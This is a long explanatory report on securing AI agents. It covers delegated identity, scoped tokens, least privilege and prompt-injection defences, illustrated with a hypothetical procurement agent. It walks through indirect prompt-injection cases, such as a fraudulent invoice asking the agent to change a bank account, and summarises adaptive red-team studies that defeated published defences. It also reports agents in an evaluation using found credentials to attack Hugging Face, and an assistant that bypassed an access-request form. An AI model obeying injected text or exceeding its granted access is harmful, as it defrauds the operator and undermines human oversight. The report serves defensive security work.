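The Chinese technology company Tencent keeps more approvals in its coding agent, CodeBuddy, but uses software to make them less frequent. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to edit them or run commands. Permission to edit lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy can ask again if a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. GovTech similarly lets developers use sandboxes where its coding agents can run some commands without constant requests, to reduce the load on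 approvers.

A technical limit stops only what someone thought to forbid. Terminal 3's hardware would block a transfer above the ceiling, but it could let through an expense claim that the agent wrongly accepted if the claim fell within the stated terms. The manufacturer could restrict payments to bank accounts on file, which would stop a transfer to a stranger but not a payment to a genuine supplier for valves that never arrived. A finance employee who knew the delivery was late might notice the error.

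Another case study describes a company that doesn't rely on automated checks alone. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, runs 26 internal agents around the clock. It trusts its agents least when they deal with outsiders, so when it created an agent for that job, it had employees vet incoming messages for attacks before the agent saw them. The company expects this human check to become unnecessary as the agent improves.

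### Where the views overlap and where they part

These positions are easier to combine than they sound. Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems. The six agencies recommend restriction, gradual expansion and established identity standards in the same document. MSD, a pharmaceutical company in IMDA's case studies, sorts agents into five levels of agency and will not enable the highest until software can enforce the company's policies while the agents run. Graduated autonomy is the most useful overall plan because an organisation can apply it to each task separately. However, it depends on technical limits to make each step safe and on identity standards to make those limits enforceable. Disagreement remains on five practical questions.

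One disagreement is over whose identity an agent should use. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own identity and only the access it needs. IMDA also wants each agent to have a unique identity, but lets the person who authorises the agent help set its permissions, which can't exceed that person's own. If a purchasing manager can see every supplier contract, an agent acting for that manager could in principle see them all too. Stability Solutions goes further and designs its internal system to have as much information as possible, so that its agents can coordinate the work of different teams.

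People also disagree about whether developers can train prompt injection away. The agencies recommend training agents on simulated attacks, but they describe controls on an agent's inputs as only a partial remedy. Stability Solutions is more hopeful, since it expects to stop vetting messages. In Google's trial with Singaporean agencies, an agent that operates a computer through its screen sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when instructed to. If better training eventually prevents this, operators can loosen other restrictions; otherwise, strict limits on access will have to be permanent.

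The disagreement over tools is about security versus convenience. NIST hopes for a market in which agents and tools from different makers connect easily. The agencies would restrict agents to an approved, regularly checked list of tools and versions, and MSD keeps agents inside their vendor's software by default. Under the stricter rules, the manufacturer would have to review each new version of its currency converter before the agent could use it.

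The agencies say a person should approve system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records before they happen. IMDA's examples also include payments and messages, so someone at the manufacturer would approve every transfer and perhaps every letter to a supplier. With Terminal 3's monthly credential, the decision comes much earlier. The agencies also suggest a compromise in which several agents must agree on a moderately important action, and a high-stakes action also needs a person's approval.

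Everyone agrees that an agent can't take the blame for harm, but it is harder to decide how to divide responsibility among the organisation, its staff and its suppliers. If a finance employee approves each transfer, that employee is an obvious person to blame, even when the request gave no sign of a problem. If software approves transfers within preset limits, attention shifts to whoever chose the limits and whoever built the system that enforces them. IMDA advises organisations to settle these responsibilities in their contracts with suppliers, and to reconsider the deployment if the remaining gaps are too risky.

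## Identity and delegated authority

Before a company can decide who is accountable for a bad payment, it has to know who or what made the payment. Access systems track this through *principals*, which are people, programs or agents recognised as distinct actors, each with its own credentials and permissions. If the manufacturer's procurement agent is a principal, the payment system lists it alongside the purchasing manager and the finance employee, and the security team can suspend it without affecting anyone else's account.

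### What goes wrong with borrowed credentials

Many people give an agent their own login instead. Fisher wrote in August 2026 that this had quickly become common with both personal and company accounts. If the purchasing manager enters their password in the procurement agent's settings, the agent can do whatever the manager can, including changing a supplier's bank details. Because the log records everything under the manager's name, neither the manager nor the manufacturer can prove whether the manager or the agent made a false payment. Security engineers call the missing property *non-repudiation*, which means having evidence good enough that an actor can't credibly deny an action. Fisher says financial transactions and the sharing of health information depend on it.

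An agent on an employee's computer often runs under the employee's local account, so it uses the employee's identity without anyone typing a password. Many developers prefer this setup, but it makes every command appear to come from the employee, gives the agent the employee's broad access, and makes it hard for the security team to keep a central list of agents.

A company can avoid tying the agent to a person by giving it an API key, a fixed secret string that one program presents to another. This is often the fastest way to get a trial agent working. But the key doesn't prove who is presenting it, and it gives broad access to a service's functions while it is valid. Fisher adds that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files, notes and logs, where an intruder or another agent can find them.

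In July 2026, during a cyber security evaluation, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated set up an unauthorised channel, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to the research organisation METR. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that the agents found working Hugging Face credentials, shared access information and exploited vulnerabilities to reach systems outside the evaluation. John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry body, cited the attack while warning about agents that pass themselves off as people, though the details bear more on stray credentials. Separate identities might have helped investigators tell the agents apart, but a credential that expired in minutes or worked only from one machine would have been much less useful to the agents.

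An agent with too much access can also cause trouble without being attacked. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, a practitioner recalls testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried to grant the access itself. If it had held a shared administrator account, the log would have shown a legitimate-looking change by that account, but not who wanted the access or whether anyone approved it.

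### What the NIST tenets require

The ten tenets that Booth and colleagues wrote for NIST address these failures together. Biometric Update condenses them as follows:

- Every agent has an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people and systems it works for.
- The operator can trace each agent to whoever launched it.
- An agent's access is minimal and temporary, and the operator can revoke it.
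- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent may do separate from what the agent decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record, which the agent cannot alter, covers its actions.

This design differs from giving a well-behaved model a password mainly in that it separates what the model chooses to do from what it is permitted to do. The procurement agent's model may decide, for good or bad reasons, to draft a payment of $50,000, but an ordinary program outside the model compares the amount with a limit and refuses the payment. NIST wants such decisions to be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer, which a language model can't guarantee.

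NIST intends organisations to use the tenets in combination. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic decisions. How strictly an organisation applies the tenets should depend on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can access. The manufacturer could reasonably apply them less strictly to an agent that books meeting rooms than to one that drafts payments.

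### How the standards fit together

Most of the tools for this already exist, because companies use them for employees and conventional programs. The manufacturer first enters the procurement agent in a register under a unique name, with its purpose and the employee who owns it. The manufacturer can then use SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard for managing accounts across several systems, to create the agent's accounts in the email, contract and payment systems and remove them when it retires the agent.

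An owner is important because people create agents easily and then forget them. Fiske's group at Kantara tried to extend its risk framework for human identities to cover agents, but found that agents needed a separate one. An agent may exist for seconds or indefinitely, and operators can copy it at scale. According to Biometric Update, the risks include identities that outlive their agents, dormant credentials that attackers can exploit, and "identity drift", in which an agent gains abilities while its permissions and level of trust stay the same. If the software company adds a contract-editing tool to the procurement agent, the owner should review the agent's entry before anyone switches the tool on.

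The agent then has to prove that it is the one in the register. It can do this by signing messages with a private cryptographic key it never shares, and any system that has the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a statement, signed by an authority both sides trust, that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a framework for issuing such identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Before issuing an identity, SPIRE checks the requesting program, for instance by confirming which machine it runs on and under which account. This check, called attestation, removes the need to keep a password in a file. NIST describes SPIFFE and SPIRE as one possible way to identify agents, and in February it was still asking whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware,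 software or organisational boundaries.

A certificate shows which program is running, but not what text its model has just read. An agent that has started to follow an attacker's instructions still presents the same valid certificate, so identity alone isn't enough to decide what the agent may do.

Under OAuth 2.0, a program called the authorisation server issues tokens, which systems such as the contract database accept. The server signs each token and writes into it what the holder may do, when the token expires and which system may accept it, so the payment system would reject a token issued for the contract database. When the agent works on someone's behalf, an extension called OAuth Token Exchange lets it swap evidence of the person's login and of its own identity for a new token that identifies both the person and the agent. The agent never receives the purchasing manager's password,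 and the payment system can tell the agent's requests from the manager's.

An ordinary token works for whoever presents it. Two methods tie it to its rightful holder. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the authorisation server links the token to the agent's public key, and the agent signs a fresh proof for each request with the matching private key. Someone who copies the token from a log can't produce the proof without that key. Mutual TLS links the token to the agent's certificate instead. TLS encrypts ordinary web traffic, and usually only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and the receiving system refuses the token if it arrives over a connection with a different certificate.

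Finally, for each request, the payment system verifies the signature, the expiry time and the proof of possession, then checks whether the manufacturer's policy allows this agent to draft this payment now. The answer can change while a token is still valid, for example if the finance department freezes the supplier's account at 9:04 and the token expires at 9:10. Companies often keep their policies in a separate program so that every system applies the same rules. Fisher points to AuthZen, a specification that gives systems a common way to query that program.

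### Narrower requests and longer chains

Traditional OAuth permissions are short labels such as "read contracts" or "write payments", which are too coarse for much of what an agent does. Rich Authorization Requests replace the label with a structured description. The procurement agent could ask to draft one payment of $3,200 to the valve supplier's account on file, against one invoice, and the authorisation server could grant exactly that. The standard defines how to express the request, but the manufacturer still has to write the rule for whether to grant it.

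Biometric Update's article illustrates a narrow authorisation with a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her access to one customer's dashboard. The assistant searches a catalogue that lists only what she is allowed to find, asks her to choose if two dashboards match, and shows her exactly what it will submit. Her confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and permission to submit a single request for viewing access. The request system accepts a matching submission once. If the connection fails after the system has saved the request, a retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a duplicate. A request for a different dashboard needs a new confirmation. The procurement agent would benefit from the same handling of retries, because a lost reply could otherwise lead it to draft the same payment twice.

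Transaction Tokens cover requests after they enter a company's systems. A draft payment may pass through a gateway, a supplier database, a fraud check and a ledger. If each system forwards the agent's original token, a thief could steal it from any of the four. If each system uses its own broad account, the ledger can't show who started the transaction. A Transaction Token carries the details of the original request along the chain, and Fisher explains that the specification is meant to help narrow authority as one actor delegates to another. He describes this as work in progress.

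Some services accept only a fixed API key, so none of this is available. The currency converter's maker may well be one of them. Vinay Thakker, the chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends a proxy for such cases in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), a Help Net Security interview. The proxy is a program that sits between the agent and the service and adds the key to each outgoing call, so the agent never sees the key. If a service accepts short-lived credentials, the proxy can verify the agent, obtain a credential for that one call and attach it.

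Thakker also describes how proxies fail. A proxy that adds credentials to any request the agent makes will also add them to the requests of an attacker who controls the agent. If all agents share a single credential behind the proxy, they look identical in the logs. A vault on the same machine as the agent only moves the secret. He concludes that a proxy concentrates an agent's authority without removing it, and needs a separate identity for each agent, least privilege and a list of approved destinations.

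### A ten-minute token for the procurement agent

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the agent to deal with the morning's invoices. The authorisation server issues a token that names the manager and the agent and lasts ten minutes. The token lets the agent read supplier contracts and draft payments of up to $5,000. The finance employee still has to release the money.

At 9:03 the agent opens a 90-page contract and starts a sub-agent to find the price clause. The agent exchanges its token for a narrower one that allows the sub-agent only to read that contract, and only until 9:05. If the contract contains hidden instructions to pay someone, the sub-agent cannot follow them because it has no access to the payment tool. This protection works only if the manufacturer configures the authorisation server to refuse any sub-agent token that is broader or lasts longer than the token it comes from.

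The manager's own login session, by contrast, might last all day. The table compares what a thief would gain from each credential.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's full session | Everything the manager can do, including reading email and changing suppliers' bank details | Until the session ends or someone closes it |
| Fixed API key for the payment system | Use every payment function the key covers | Until someone replaces the key |
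| Agent's token | Read supplier contracts and draft payments of up to $5,000 | Ten minutes at most |
| Sub-agent's token | Read one contract | Two minutes at most |
| Either token, with DPoP or mutual TLS | Nothing, unless the thief can also use the matching private key | – |

The agent's token is much safer than the session, but two of its limits are weaker than they look. The $5,000 ceiling applies to each payment, not to the total. In ten minutes, a thief could use a program to draft 50 payments of $4,900, a total of $245,000, and the finance employee might release a few of them. The manufacturer should also cap the total and restrict payments to accounts on file. The time limit does little to prevent copying. If the sub-agent's token covered the whole database, a program that downloads ten documents a second could take 1,200 contracts in two minutes. Restricting the token to one contract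 protects the others, however long the token lasts.

Short token lifetimes can also interrupt long tasks, so developers may store a refresh token beside the short-lived one to let the agent keep obtaining replacements. Thakker calls a refresh token in the same environment "a long-lived secret by another name". A thief who copies both tokens can keep access for far longer than ten minutes.

The protections in the table's last row do not help if an attacker controls the agent itself, because the agent then signs the attacker's requests with its own key and the payment system receives a valid token from the right holder. Only the limits on amounts, accounts and documents still apply.

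### Whose identity the agent should use

Most published advice now favours a separate identity for the agent. The Technology Policy Institute, an American think tank, summarised responses to another NIST consultation in *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). A large group of respondents wanted each agent to have unique, verifiable credentials, limited permissions and revocation at machine speed. Vendors of identity products have a commercial interest in that answer, but NIST, which does not sell them, reached a similar one. Fisher says agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates them.

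The user's identity is still useful because it limits what the agent can access. An agent with its own broad permissions might read a confidential file for anyone who asks.

Thakker's solution depends on whom the agent works for. An agent that does a job for the business runs under its own identity, with permissions for that job. In his example, the agent sorts support tickets from every customer, so it can read the queue but can change only labels and routing. An agent that does a task for one person also has its own identity, but each request carries the person's identity as well. The agent can do only what it and the person are both allowed to do, and the logs include both names.

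This works well for the procurement agent, which does both kinds of work. It processes the daily invoices on behalf of the business. When a junior buyer asks it to summarise the valve contract, it should combine its permissions with the buyer's, and refuse if the buyer has no right to see the contract. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for multiple principals within one task. The rule is then harder to apply. If the buyer and a director both ask for parts of the same report, the system has to track whose permission each piece of material came in under, or give both of them only what the buyer may see.

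Spruce Systems (2026), an identity company, proposed in its comments to NIST that each agent keep a stable identity for auditing but hold permissions only for a task or session. NIST had asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or temporary, and this is a sensible answer, at least for an agent that works every day. A sub-agent that runs for two minutes has little need for a permanent identity, provided its token identifies the agent that started it.

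### Least privilege when the task is unpredictable

Least privilege depends on knowing what a task requires. NIST asked how to apply it when an agent's necessary actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". For example, the procurement agent might need only the contract to resolve a disputed invoice, or it might need delivery records, last year's prices and an email from the warehouse.

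Companies have traditionally assigned permissions by role, so every purchasing clerk gets the same ones. This makes permissions easy to review, but roles tend to collect permissions that nobody removes. Fisher expects agents to make excess access more dangerous because they work faster than people, try several routes to a goal and may use unexpected tools or data. He says they could delete entire datasets or codebases. Even an agent with strict limits may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding an abandoned credential.

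The alternative is to grant access at run time. The agent starts with almost none and gets more when a task calls for it, which security engineers call just-in-time access. Next Generation Access Control, one of the standards on NIST's list, suits this because it represents users, files, their attributes and the access policies as one connected graph that events can change. When the finance department marks an invoice as disputed, the system could open that delivery's records to the agent, then close them when the dispute ends.

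Run-time decisions depend on reliable facts. NIST asked how an agent could convey the intent of its actions. If the policy program accepts the agent's own explanation ("I need the bank records to resolve this dispute"), an attacker who can influence the model can also influence the explanation. The dispute flag in the finance system is a much safer basis for the decision because the agent can't set it. Asking a person to decide each time avoids the problem but leads to approval fatigue, where people agree to requests without reading them.

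Thakker offers a simpler division in his example of an agent that changes a company's computing infrastructure. The agent may propose a change and run a plan to preview it, but applying the change requires a separate permission and the same review as a person's work. The manufacturer could use a fixed role to set the agent's maximum access, let run-time rules grant access within that limit, and allow reading far more freely than writing. Some unpredictability would remain, and the agent would sometimes stop because it lacked a document it legitimately needed, but these drawbacks are acceptable for payments.

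### Delegation across organisations

Inside the manufacturer, one authorisation server can trace authority from the purchasing manager to the agent and on to its sub-agent. The chain is harder to trace once it leaves the company. Suppose the procurement agent asks the valve supplier's sales agent for an earlier delivery, and the sales agent asks a haulier's booking agent for an express lorry at an extra $200. The haulier needs to know that the supplier's agent is genuine and that somebody has agreed to pay, but it has no access to the manufacturer's register and no reason to trust the manufacturer's authorisation server.

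The companies could agree to accept each other's tokens, but each would then depend on how well the others protect their keys, configure their policies and remove old agents. The identity company Hushmesh made this point in a comment under Fisher's post. It argued that these dependencies accumulate as agents from different organisations work together, and that existing identity systems therefore need a new foundation. Hushmesh has its own design to promote, but the problem is real, because the haulier could receive a validly signed order that the manufacturer never approved if the supplier made a mistake.

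Standards for identity and delegation across companies are less mature than those for a single company. Fisher lists Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) and the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant as emerging work that builds on SPIFFE and OAuth. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said at a conference that SPIFFE, SPIRE and WIMSE can help identify programs. He added that tracing delegated actions across boundaries needs many other components, Biometric Update reports.

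A delegation chain can also drift from its original purpose even if every step is authorised. Another reader of Fisher's post observed that an agent may switch tools, delegate to a second agent or change its approach, with proper authorisation each time, until nobody can tell whether the work still matches the original grant. In the delivery example, the manufacturer asked for an earlier date and may end up paying for a lorry it never discussed. A spending limit passed along with the request would help more than a complete list of the agents involved.

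Revocation has limits too. If the manufacturer cancels the supplier's access to its production schedule, the supplier's agent can't fetch the schedule again, but it may already hold a copy. Atsign, an open-source identity project, claimed in the same discussion that its design lets revocation apply to data already delivered. It is hard to see how that could work for text that another company's model has read and summarised.

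### Agents that act for consumers

A shop has even less control over agents than a business partner does. A customer may give an agent a password, and the shop sees what looks like an ordinary login. Fisher says companies may struggle to tell such an agent from a human. If the valve supplier runs a web shop and blocks automated visitors to keep out fraudsters, it may also block a legitimate customer's agent.

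The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys (cryptographic logins that replace passwords), is in the early stages of exploring how to issue agents authenticators bound to their users' identities. Fisher warns that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one. Agents can encourage this habit. The Model Context Protocol's elicitation feature lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information during a task, such as a delivery address. Someone could also use it to ask for a password, though the protocol warns against using it for sensitive information.

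A shop may know that an agent is authorised without knowing whether the customer wanted a particular purchase. Dominic Forrest of iProov, a company that sells face verification, argues that a valid passkey can't show whether a person or an agent gave the approval. iProov has released open-source software that asks for a live face before an important action. The practitioner who described Emily's request would accept either a biometric check or a passkey tap for higher-risk requests, because the agent shouldn't be able to produce either. Forrest and the practitioner differ on whether an agent can get the passkey, which depends on where the customer stores it. Whichever method is used, the proof should cover the exact purchase the customer saw.

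For now, credit card rules provide the protection against fraudulent purchases by agents, according to Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates. Courts and lawmakers have also developed law on delegation, but for human representatives such as estate agents. Both kinds of law depend on evidence of what happened. Kotz reports in *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI* that two industry coalitions told NIST they want records that clearly distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. They warn that trust in commerce through agents will otherwise erode, particularly for expensive purchases.

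### Gaps in standards and adoption

NIST has admitted a gap between its tenets and current standards, and it treats closing it as the purpose of its project. The evidence above suggests that the gap is widest for agents that cross company boundaries, for consumer agents, and for proof of what a person intended. The gap is smaller within a single company, where Fisher says organisations can already issue narrow, temporary tokens that work with only one system, though he expects the standards to evolve.

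A standard can also exist long before companies use it well. A working group at the OpenID Foundation (2026), the body behind a widely used login standard, told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained control from identity systems whose use is still maturing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), published in March, is an industry attempt to turn the principles into design patterns for builders.

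Neutral figures on adoption are scarce. NIST has no identity product to sell, but its evidence consists of comments and observations without percentages. It reports that many vendors are building registries and delegation systems for agents, but that just-in-time access is still far from universal and sharing passwords with agents has become common. The project's NCCoE page now has a summary of the comments. The centre's planned demonstrations should give better evidence about what works with commercially available products, but they will not measure how many companies have stopped giving agents their employees' passwords.

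## Resistance to prompt injection

A narrow token limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but an attacker who can persuade the agent to misuse its own credential doesn't need to steal one. Suppose a fraudster posing as the manufacturer's valve supplier emails it an ordinary invoice. The email asks the reader to replace the supplier's bank account on file before paying. If the procurement agent's model treats the request as part of its job, and the agent has permission to edit supplier records, the next payment will go to the fraudster.

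In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this *indirect* prompt injection, because the attacker's instruction sits in material that the model processes while doing a task for someone else. In *direct* prompt injection, the user supplies the instruction, as when a junior buyer tells the agent to disregard its payment limit. Operators usually have more reason to worry about indirect attacks, because the attacker needs no account or password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it.

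Injected instructions can reach a model through email. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add web search results and the output of tools, which can send arbitrary instructions back to the model. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without any user action.

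### The agent as a confused deputy

The fraudster has no right to change the manufacturer's supplier records, but the agent does, so the email turns the agent into a confused deputy. A system that checks only whether the agent may edit supplier records will allow the change.

The bank account example shows why NIST wants companies to combine several controls against prompt injection. Least privilege is enough if the agent never needs to edit bank details. If the agent needs that permission for other work, a policy program outside the model can still block the change, however cleverly the email is worded. The program can check the delegation record, which shows that the purchasing manager asked the agent only to process invoices today.

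Fraudsters have long sent similar emails to human clerks, and careful companies check them by phoning the supplier on a number they already have. The same check works for an agent. But an agent is more likely than a clerk to obey a sentence in white text at the foot of an invoice, and it can process far more emails in a morning.

### What the guidance recommends

The six agencies want developers to give the model's context a clear *instruction hierarchy* and agents to consider how much they can trust each source. Emails and tool results rank below the developer's rules and the user's requests. A model that follows this order would treat the line about the bank account as a fact about the email ("the sender wants us to change the account") and continue with the invoice.

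Models don't always follow the hierarchy. Cross, writing for a trade news site, reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override it but only 97.13% of indirect ones. On those figures, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

The filters that the agencies recommend might score each supplier email and hold back suspicious ones before the agent reads them. The agencies also want controls at tool calls. These checks work best when the expected answer has a strict form. For example, the currency converter should return a number, so a few lines of code can reject anything else, including an attacker's written instructions. A contract or an email has no such form, so the filter has to judge its meaning.

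Other recommendations assume that some attacks will get through. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell developers to define explicit control flows, so that an agent can't plan actions beyond its authorised objectives, and to separate agents with different functions. They also suggest having a second agent check new tasks against policy before the first one acts. This check is weaker if both agents read the same email, because an injection that works on one model may work on the other.

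The agencies expect input controls to only "partially mitigate" many common risks, but neither they nor NIST explains how to divide effort between making the model harder to fool and limiting the damage when someone fools it. Researchers and companies disagree about the right balance, which depends largely on how well hardened models resist attacks.

### Training models to resist

Developers harden a model by gathering injection attempts, keeping the ones that work and training the model to ignore them. Anthropic's browser agent also uses classifiers to look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive parts of a page's interface, and the company employs people to keep attacking the agent. OpenAI has automated much of the attacking. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes using self-play, in which models improve by competing, to train a model that finds weaknesses. OpenAI then uses those weaknesses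 to strengthen other models before wider release. The company says its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

This approach requires little work from operators. When the software company installs a better model, the procurement agent becomes harder to fool and can still do everything it did before.

Resistance to prompt injection has recently improved substantially. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that, without added safeguards, attacks on the model succeeded 3.70% of the time with extended thinking, compared with 31.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. If those scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

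Training a model on more attacks doesn't always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's attacks and tested both copies against three new attacks.

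The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. In its worst result, attackers hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, against 11 of 40 for the other copy. The test was small and used only tasks on which simple attacks already worked, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute it partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it reuses it with new wording, so the model trains on thousands of versions of a few attacks.

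The PIPETTE system rewards its attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks. Attackers who rewrote their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The hardened model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original (64.95% against 61.86%), so training an agent to resist injection need not make it worse at ordinary tasks.

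A filter can interfere more with an agent's work. Under one attack in the same study, a filter called PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using it completed only 16.19% of its users' tasks. PromptGuard discards any flagged document in full, including the parts the agent needs. In the manufacturer's case, a fraudster could stop the valve supplier from getting paid just by adding suspicious text to documents the agent has to read.

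### Attackers who adapt

Old attacks are a poor test of a new defence because real attackers look for its particular weaknesses. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the difference this makes in January 2025. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each AgentDojo scenario, the agent had a legitimate task but came across data containing instructions for a harmful one. The agent counted as hijacked if it completed the harmful task.

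The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, using some of the tasks in a simulated office, and tried them on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. It also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system the agent works in. The model is now two years old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. But the tests show that a model that looks fairly safe against known attacks can easily fall to new ones.

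*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to 12 published defences. Some protect against injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to obtain content the developer forbids. Three of the 12 rely on extra wording in the prompt, three on training, four on filters and two on a test meant to be kept secret from attackers.

For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to defeat it. Their automated attacks generate several texts, score how close each comes to success, and use the best to generate the next batch. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. The attacks got past most of the 12 defences more than 90% of the time, though most of the defences' developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

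| Defence | Type | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust | Prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Prompt | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filter | – | Above 90% |
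| PIGuard | Filter | – | 71% |
| MELON, which reruns the agent without the user's request to see whether it makes the same tool calls | Secret test | – | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every scenario.

These attackers had advantages that the manufacturer's fraudster would lack. They had ample computing power, and the automated attack on the filters received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, whereas the fraudster learns only whether the money arrives. However, an attacker can practice on any downloadable model or filter, then send one polished email. Nasr and colleagues still think filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

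Five of the researchers had also helped design CaMeL, which restricts what a model can do after an injection succeeds, and none of the 12 defences worked that way. The paper is therefore strong evidence against trusting a hardened model alone, but it doesn't test whether restricting the model works better. It also doesn't rule out better training as a defence. From earlier work on image recognition, the researchers conclude that training gives meaningful protection only when it generates new attacks as it goes along. OpenAI's self-play appears to be an attempt at this.

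*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a larger competition in which 464 people attacked 13 of the most advanced models. They made 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. Attacks that worked on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A fraudster could therefore develop an attack against the most robust model available and expect it to work on the cheaper, less robust one in the manufacturer's agent.

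### Low rates and repeated attempts

Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for an attacker who adapts and combines several known techniques. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* rightly calls this a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so an attacker can easily make 100 attempts.

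Real attempts are not independent, however, and measured results are lower than the formula predicts, as the table shows. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two later models from Anthropic's system card, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

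| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average of five harmful tasks (CAISI) | 57% | 80% within 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Schneier on Security) | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
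| Claude Opus 5 (Schneier on Security) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The gap probably arises because an average hides large differences between scenarios. If an attack works half the time in two of 20 scenarios and never in the other 18, the average success rate for one attempt is 5%. After 100 attempts, the attacker will almost certainly have succeeded in the two weak scenarios and in none of the others, so the success rate is 10%, not the 99% that the formula gives. But if an operator's agent resembles one of the weak scenarios, a persistent attacker is still nearly certain to succeed.

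Average success rates also hide differences in harm. Success rates differed greatly across CAISI's attack tasks, which included sending an innocuous email and running a malicious program. The agent often ran the program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The manufacturer should care far more about the success rate of attacks that change a bank account than about the average for all attacks.

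The strength of the attacks matters just as much. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the public competition but 4.7% on the benchmark from Gray Swan, the AI security company that hosted the competition. This is most likely because the competition counted every attempt, however clumsy, while the benchmark used attacks that were already very strong.

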